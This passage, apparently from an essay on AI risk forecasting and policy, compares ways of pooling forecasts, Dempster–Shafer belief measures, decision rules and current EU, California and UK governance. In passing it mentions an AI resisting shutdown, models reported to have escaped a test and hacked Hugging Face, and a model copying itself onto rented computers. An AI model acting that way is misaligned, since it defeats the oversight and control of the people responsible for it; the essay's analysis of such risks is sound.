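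The same group gave both figures, so a difference in evidence can't explain the gap between the 0.2% implied by their step estimates and their direct estimate of 1%. Part of the gap may not reflect inconsistent forecasts, since multiplying the median estimates for each step doesn't give the median of everyone's products. The rest suggests that the forecasters put some of the steps too low or the total too high. It would be better to show each forecaster both of their own numbers and ask which one they want to change than to average the two figures, which would hide the inconsistency.

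### When a model gives 0.1% and a panel gives 5%

Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance that an AI failure blacks out a whole country within ten years, and a panel of experts gives 5%. The obvious compromise is to weight them equally, but that still requires choosing a rule for pooling them.

| Weight on the model | Mean | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.59% | 0.15% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 0.27% |
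| 50% | 2.55% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 1.9% |

The model-failure formula gives exactly the mean, 2.55%, for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is flawed and who would trust the panel in that case. Logarithmic pooling suits someone who sees both figures as rough measurements of the same risk.

Weather forecasters can use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues suggest it for AI risk, but catastrophes that haven't happened provide no outcomes to compare with the predictions. The weights have to come from finding out why the model and the expert panel disagree.

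Experts' probabilities and a model's result often differ because they cover different risks. The model might cover only faulty software updates, while the panel is mostly worried about an AI system that resists being switched off. The two figures are then compatible, and averaging them makes no sense. The panel should estimate the risk from each route separately, and the analyst should add the missing route to the model. Sometimes the supposed model result is only an input to a risk model, as Touzet and colleagues point out about scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Such a score isn't a probability of harm, so a low one can't directly contradict the panel's 5%.

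If the model includes the route to disaster that the panel fears, the panel should be able to say which of the model's numbers is wrong. Suppose the model's 0.1% comes from three steps, each with a 10% chance. To reach the panel's 5%, all three chances would have to rise to about 37%. Raising only one would not be enough, because it would have to be 500%, which is impossible. Experts who see this may find that they disagree strongly with the model about two of the steps, or that they had never thought the disaster through.

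The panel may also know something the model leaves out, such as an unpublished safety test or a near miss at a power company. If so, the analyst should add that evidence to the model and run it again. Experts who can't name any such evidence deserve less weight, though not always none. Carlsmith suggests that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging how much each consideration matters, which is hard to put into a written argument. That is a fair reason to give some weight to people with a good record on similar questions, but it doesn't justify relying on a panel that has no such record.

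Finally, the weights should reflect how well the experts and the model have predicted other events. A model that correctly predicted the frequency of smaller blackouts deserves some extra weight for the routes to a blackout that it covers, as does a panel whose members predicted last year's AI incidents well. But a good record should only shift the weights, not determine them, because neither kind of success shows much about how well a national blackout can be predicted.

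If the model covers the route to disaster that worries the panel, has predicted smaller blackouts well, and the panel can't name anything it leaves out, I would lean heavily towards the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed. Using the panel's 5% as the risk if it is flawed and the model's 0.1% if it isn't, the combined risk is 0.59%. If the model leaves out the route that worries the panel, its 0.1% is irrelevant to that route. The estimate then depends on how much one trusts the panel, and might reasonably be anywhere from under 1% to 5%.

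### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the problem is asking for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn proposes adding two numbers from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

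If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, or 17%, because you know of one star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%, because up to four sides could have stars. The gap comes entirely from not having seen the other three sides. The probability is 1/3 if you assume the hidden sides have the same proportion of stars as the ones you have seen, or 42% if you think each is equally likely to be a star or a blank.

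Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). He then shows that two groups with very different probabilities could have the same Belief, using the 22-person debate about AI risk in which the sceptics began at 0.1% and the worried group at 25%.

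| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.9% |

If these were their real views, both groups would see equally little evidence that a catastrophe is coming and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. More research on possible safeguards might then narrow their disagreement, but more stories about how AI could kill everyone would not.

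But Lohn chose these numbers to show what is possible, and nobody asked the participants for theirs. He thinks the groups probably did differ in Belief, judging by the arguments each gave.

Combining several experts' probabilities is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) represents each expert as a crowd and pairs every member of one crowd with every member of the other. In 3% of the pairs (0.15 × 0.2), both people expect a catastrophe. In 68%, neither does, and in the other 29%, they disagree.

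*Dempster's rule* throws away the contradictory pairs. Catastrophe then has 3 of the remaining 71 parts, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. *Yager's rule* keeps those pairs and counts them as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Yager's rule makes more sense if the experts disagree because neither knows enough.

The result depends even more on what the experts meant by 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% expressed ignorance instead of confidence that all will be well, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If they did express confidence, an analyst who considers both experts only 30% reliable gets a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of just under 60% from either rule.

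| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty, but the experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but the experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts mostly don't. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling. In the 30% case, this method gives a Belief of 5.2%, between the two experts' figures.

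### Objections to Lohn's proposal

Lohn concedes that the rules can give different, and sometimes paradoxical, answers. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards every pair of opinions that conflict, which leaves a tumour as the certain diagnosis even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning almost all the weight to ignorance, but then it offers the patient hardly any guidance.

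He also accepts that experts have much less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability, so their answers might be less accurate. They would still be putting numbers on things nobody knows. His main defence is that experts could communicate the uncertainty better with these numbers. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of probabilistic reasoning in AI and a frequent critic of the theory, agrees that its language suits the way people summarise evidence.

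The formula for probability also leaves out ignorance, so it gives a 100% chance of catastrophe when an expert has very little evidence for one and none against it (C = 0.001, N = 0, I = 0.999). When the experts admit no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same result as assuming that both started from 50% before seeing their evidence, which is why 15% and 20% combine to only 4.2%. If both had started from 1% and reached the same estimates, their separate evidence would imply an 81% chance of catastrophe.

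Plausibility is also a poor way to rank dangers, because it is close to 100% for anything that nobody has much evidence against, which might include a hostile visit from aliens. A high Plausibility figure therefore can't show which poorly understood threat most deserves funding, though Lohn expects such figures to encourage stronger action on AI.

His simplest suggestion still holds despite these problems. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against one. Experts could answer both questions in words, without any rule for combining the answers, and this would show whether a 5% estimate reflects strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either.

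### Ranges or single numbers?

A more familiar option is to give a range of probabilities. In the national blackout example, a forecaster might put the risk between 0.1% and 5%. A range reflects how little anyone knows, but it can leave a decision unresolved. Suppose a power company can spend $1 million on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $100 million loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. Because the forecaster's range extends both above and below 1%, the company can't decide from the range alone.

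The company needs another rule. It could plan for the top of the range, which is cautious, or use the middle. Combining the estimates into a single number doesn't avoid this choice, because whoever combines them has to choose a method. The mean of the model's and the panel's probabilities is 2.55%, high enough to justify buying the safeguard, while logarithmic pooling gives 0.7%, which is too low.

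Probability ranges are also hard to score. Singh, Chau and Muandet explain in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) that a forecaster who believes a range can't tell which report would earn the best expected score, because the best report is different for each probability in the range. They confirm earlier proofs that no ordinary scoring rule can always reward such a forecaster for reporting the range they really believe.

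Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. If the forecaster knows how the user will turn a range into a decision, the indecision disappears. But a forecaster who knows that only the midpoint counts could report 0% to 5.1% instead of 0.1% to 5% and get the same score. So the user announces several possible rules and the chance of using each, and the score depends on which one is drawn. They prove that, with suitable rules and chances, reporting the true range is the forecaster's best strategy. Like every scoring rule, though, this method needs a known outcome.

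Defenders of single numbers can point out that the ends of a range are no easier to justify than its middle. A forecaster may be unable to say why a range should end at 5% and not 8%. Single numbers are also easier to score, compare and pool, and people often have to act before better evidence arrives. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also a choice.

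I think this defence mostly succeeds for a single decision that can't wait. A company that cares only about its expected costs has to reduce a range to one number before it can act. The defence is weaker if the company can wait and learn more. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions. The right decision also depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate.

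The power company example shows how much the last of these can be worth. Suppose the company's 2.55% is the average of two equally likely possibilities. Either the route the panel fears is real and the total risk is 5%, or it is not real and the risk is 0.1%. Buying the safeguard now saves an average of $1.55 million after its cost. If a study could first establish whether the route is real, the company would buy the safeguard only if the risk was 5%, and the average saving would rise to $2 million. The study is therefore worth up to $450,000. If the 2.55% were instead a figure that no research could change, the study would be worth nothing.

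## Should governments act on these forecasts?

A government that acts on a forecast spends taxpayers' money or limits what people may do. Unlike a power company that buys a safeguard with its own money, it therefore has to be able to explain the forecast to people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can't do this for any forecast of extinction from AI.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

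*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". It argues that a government that acts on a probability owes the public an explanation, which it has to get from the forecaster. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't owe one, since people can ignore the odds. The explanation has to be better when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others. The paper's example is a limit on open AI models, which anyone can download. Companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger that may never arise.

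Narayanan and Kapoor find that forecasts of extinction from AI rest only on opinion, with no similar past cases, well-supported theory or relevant track record behind them. They praise the XPT for publishing its methods and its participants' reasons, but they consider those reasons speculation of a kind anyone might offer. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' estimates and publish the combined result.

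Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers help officials think. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own view techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts put a precise number on a vague fear, and that officials take away only the vague fear.

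The objection applies only to public policy, and even there Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. These events aren't rare, so someone who has predicted several of them correctly will probably predict the next one well too. Preparing for job losses also restricts people much less than stopping AI development, so the forecast behind it needs less justification.

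Even these forecasts depend on good definitions. When the essay appeared, over 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus had given a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams, which they think are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. They would prefer forecasts of direct effects, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI.

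They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they consider them unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of an existential catastrophe.

### Deciding without a number

Tetlock and colleagues argue that ignoring a danger means judging it improbable, and this applies to AI policy too. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that "this evidence doesn't justify a ban" is a different claim from "the risk is below 1%". But a finance ministry that gives AI safety $10 million instead of $1 billion has still made a rough judgement about the size of the risk, and nobody can examine that judgement until someone states it.

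Words also hide disagreement. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how President Kennedy asked his military chiefs in 1961 about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the chance of success at about 30% but told him it was "fair". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy reportedly took it as more encouraging, and the invasion failed. In another study the paper cites, the middle half of people's interpretations of the word "possible" spanned up to 43 percentage points. People misread numbers too, as Khan's remark suggests, but others could see the 15% and object to it.

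People can also hold forecasters accountable more easily when they give numbers. Metaculus's combined forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Officials could follow the forecast as it changed and grade it afterwards. This example gives little support for forecasting extinction, because nobody will ever grade those forecasts. It better supports forecasting events that might come first, such as a large AI-run cyberattack.

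The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument came from a reader of their essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would increase the risk. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but don't consider whether those policies would be good enough if the risk is high. A policy that works if the risk is 0.01% could fail if it is 10%.

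### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a footnote that people who use high estimates of AI risk to call for limits on freedom must defend them, including against the charge that the estimates are biased upwards. In their view, low estimates would need the same scrutiny only if someone used them to justify restrictions.

This rule is reasonable because a government could ban almost anything if imagining a disaster were enough to justify a ban. But the rule treats restrictions as the only way to impose something on people without their consent. A company that releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and governments often require whoever creates a risk to show that it is acceptable. For example, a regulator can keep a new airliner from carrying passengers until the manufacturer shows that it is safe, without having to prove that it would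 crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that aviation regulators have decades of accident records and know how aircraft fail. The lack of such evidence for AI, however, makes claims of safety as hard to support as claims of danger. A mistaken ban is also easier to undo than a mistaken release, because a government can lift a ban next year, even if some of the lost time and investment won't come back, while nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

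Their claim that restrictions would make catastrophe more likely is also a forecast. It could be right, for example if restrictions pushed development into countries with weaker safeguards. But anyone who bases policy on it has to meet the same standard of evidence as someone relying on the opposing forecasts.

The burden of proof for a policy should therefore depend more on how serious its drawbacks are and whether it can be reversed than on which side proposes it. A ban on open models needs strong evidence, while a duty to report serious accidents needs much less because it restricts companies very little and produces evidence that both sides lack.

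### A $1 billion safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss. If the chance without the safeguard is *p*, the safeguard reduces the average loss by *p* × $500 billion. This equals the $1 billion cost when *p* is 0.2%, so the safeguard is worth its price if *p* is higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers believe a risk is 1% or 0.01%. The table shows the difference for three safeguards that each halve the chance of the same loss.

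| Cost of the safeguard | Break-even chance | Worth it at 0.01%? | Worth it at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.002% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | No | Yes |
| $100 billion | 20% | No | No |

The hundredfold disagreement changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between $50 million and $5 billion. Both forecasters would buy a cheaper safeguard and reject a more expensive one. Officials can therefore avoid much argument by first calculating the break-even probability and then checking whether serious forecasts fall on both sides of it.

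The break-even chance also depends on how well the safeguard works, which a forecast of disaster doesn't measure. If the safeguard removes only a twentieth of the risk instead of half, the break-even chance rises from 0.2% to 2%. If it halves the risk but also causes $20 billion in losses by delaying useful products, the total cost is $21 billion and the break-even chance is 4.2%.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that "no precautions" is harder to define for AI than for climate change. Analysts can describe fairly clearly what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. An expert might answer 0.1% because they expect governments to require the safeguard. If officials then rejected the safeguard because 0.1% is below the break-even chance, they would be relying on a forecast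 that assumed they would require it.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying probabilities by losses gives strange results when the loss is large enough. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future. If the future could hold ten quadrillion people, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average, more than most hospitals could save with the same money. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything a person gives up by believing in God.

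Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion benefit from no benefit, or from a harm of the same size. A law meant to make AI safer could just as easily raise the risk by one in a trillion. The method also lets whoever imagines the largest loss set the priorities. If the loss is infinite, the method can no longer rank actions, because every action with any chance of preventing the loss has infinite value.

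One remedy is to ignore any danger whose probability is below some cutoff. But a thousand separate dangers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, together carry about a 1% chance of at least one disaster, and a government could ignore all of them under this rule. Another remedy is to cap how much any loss can count. Depending on the cap, a government could then treat the deaths of eight billion people as hardly worse than the deaths of four billion.

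The XPT's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were far larger than this, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Such numbers are worth taking seriously even without counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million deaths on average. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a believable 1% would have drastic implications, such as spending far more on prevention or even stopping AI development, but they reject the figure because they think it has no basis. The comparison with Pascal is a good objection to reorganising society over a one-in-a-billion risk, but it doesn't help decide whether the risk is 1%.

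### Methods that rely less on a single forecast

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and damage, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) call this "predict-then-act" in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* and argue that it is poorly suited to AI because expert estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

*Robust decision making*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy against many possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, revise it and test it again. They look for a policy that works acceptably in most futures, even if it is the best in none. For example, requiring power companies to keep manual controls would help after a software error, a cyberattack or an AI's escape from control.

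But someone has to choose the futures, and that choice can replace probabilities without anyone noticing. The US government once used 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, to work out what its emergency services needed, and the resulting list leaned heavily towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when a team gives every scenario equal weight, the kinds of disaster that appear in the most scenarios count the most.

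*Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing when nobody can agree on probabilities. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best option in the same situation. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table compares doing nothing, the $1 billion safeguard, and a $40 billion ban that removes the risk completely. Each figure is the cost of the policy plus the average loss, in billions of dollars.

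| Option | If the chance is 0.01% | If it is 5% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| Safeguard | 1.05 | 26 | 251 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If officials consider only the first two columns, the largest regret is $24 billion for doing nothing, $0.95 billion for the safeguard and $39.9 billion for the ban, so the safeguard is the best choice under minimax regret. Adding the third column raises the safeguard's largest regret to $211 billion and leaves the ban's at $39.9 billion, which makes the ban the best choice. This result doesn't depend on how plausible the 50% is, so anyone who gets an extreme enough figure onto the list can reverse the decision. Pascal's wager has a similar problem.

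The power company's study of its blackout risk illustrates the *value of information*, the amount by which learning something would improve a decision. A study could also help the government decide whether to buy the $1 billion safeguard. If the chance of the $1 trillion loss over ten years is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, learning the true figure at once would raise the average gain from $1.525 billion to $2 billion, because the government would buy the safeguard only if the chance were 1%. The study would then be worth $475 million.

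Real studies take time, and a disaster could happen before they finish. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, each year of delay loses $250 million of protection on average. A one-year study is then worth at most $225 million, and a two-year study isn't worth waiting for, though the government could buy the safeguard and still run the study. A more serious objection is that the calculation requires a guess at how likely each answer is, which is what the forecasters disagree about. Few studies would settle the matter, either. In the project that brought together 22 worried and sceptical forecasters, answering one of the best questions would have narrowed the gap between the typical pair by only about 5%.

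In an *if-then commitment*, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a certain event happens. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon unless it adds stronger safeguards. Nobody has to predict when such a model will arrive. Incidents can also trigger action, though often without a plan. For example, OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. After its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

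These commitments only work if people agree that something has triggered them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, AI companies' thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. Competition also tempts companies to weaken their promises, and in February 2026 Anthropic made any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. Waiting for an incident is even riskier, since the first serious one could be the catastrophe. Setting thresholds also requires prediction, because someone has to judge how dangerous each capability is.

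### What governments do now

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign to model each of these risks with "state-of-the-art" methods and estimate its probability and severity. They may give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely", instead of percentages.

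Under the code, the decision to release a model depends mainly on what it can do. Companies define risk tiers by capability, explain which tiers are acceptable, and leave a safety margin based partly on how accurate similar assessments have been. If the risk isn't acceptable, they are not allowed to proceed. They also have to estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and may use surveys and combined forecasts. So the code gives forecasts of milestones a formal role, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would like, but sets no fixed role for forecasts of catastrophe.

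The code's weak point is that each company proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. Jackson and colleagues add that the code doesn't define "state of the art" for risk modelling, and that specialists don't agree on what it means.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

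California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition sets no minimum probability, so lawyers could argue over whether a 0.1% chance is "material".

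California's threshold is also much lower than those in most forecasts. LEAP's question about a smaller disaster required 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is a hundred times California's financial limit, and it didn't count injuries. The 62% probability that LEAP's experts gave for such a disaster by 2050 therefore doesn't estimate the risk that California regulates.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but they don't have to show that a model meets any particular standard before release. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend whether to require outside checks and emergency shutdown powers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A US Justice Department task force targets state AI laws, including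 California's. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

Britain relies more openly on likelihood. Its National Risk Register ranks threats by likelihood and impact, using a confidential assessment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, that assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 per year.

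Most published forecasts would put AI above the likelihood floor. Even the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is roughly 1 in 80,000 per year, and their 2.13% chance by 2100 averages about 1 in 3,700 per year. The two-year limit is a bigger obstacle, because most of the forecast risk comes later. The register also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure, so it doesn't rank a sudden AI disaster alongside floods and pandemics.

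Ranking a risk highly doesn't guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading the virus, as happened with Covid.

Partly for this reason, Britain also checks what the government could do in an emergency. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues want to extend this *capability-based planning* to AI. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off. They can ask these questions without knowing how likely such an event is.

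The team listed 65 government capabilities and 28 scenarios, and has so far rated 13 of the capabilities. Most would not be ready in time unless the government prepared them in advance. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the team tried. If that result holds, a government could start on both before settling how likely an AI disaster is. The result is tentative because at most two people rated each capability and the team chose the scenarios itself.

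Capability-based planning also can't show when to pay for an expensive capability, or how much of a limited budget should go to AI instead of flood defences. To decide that, officials still have to compare how likely an AI disaster and a flood are.
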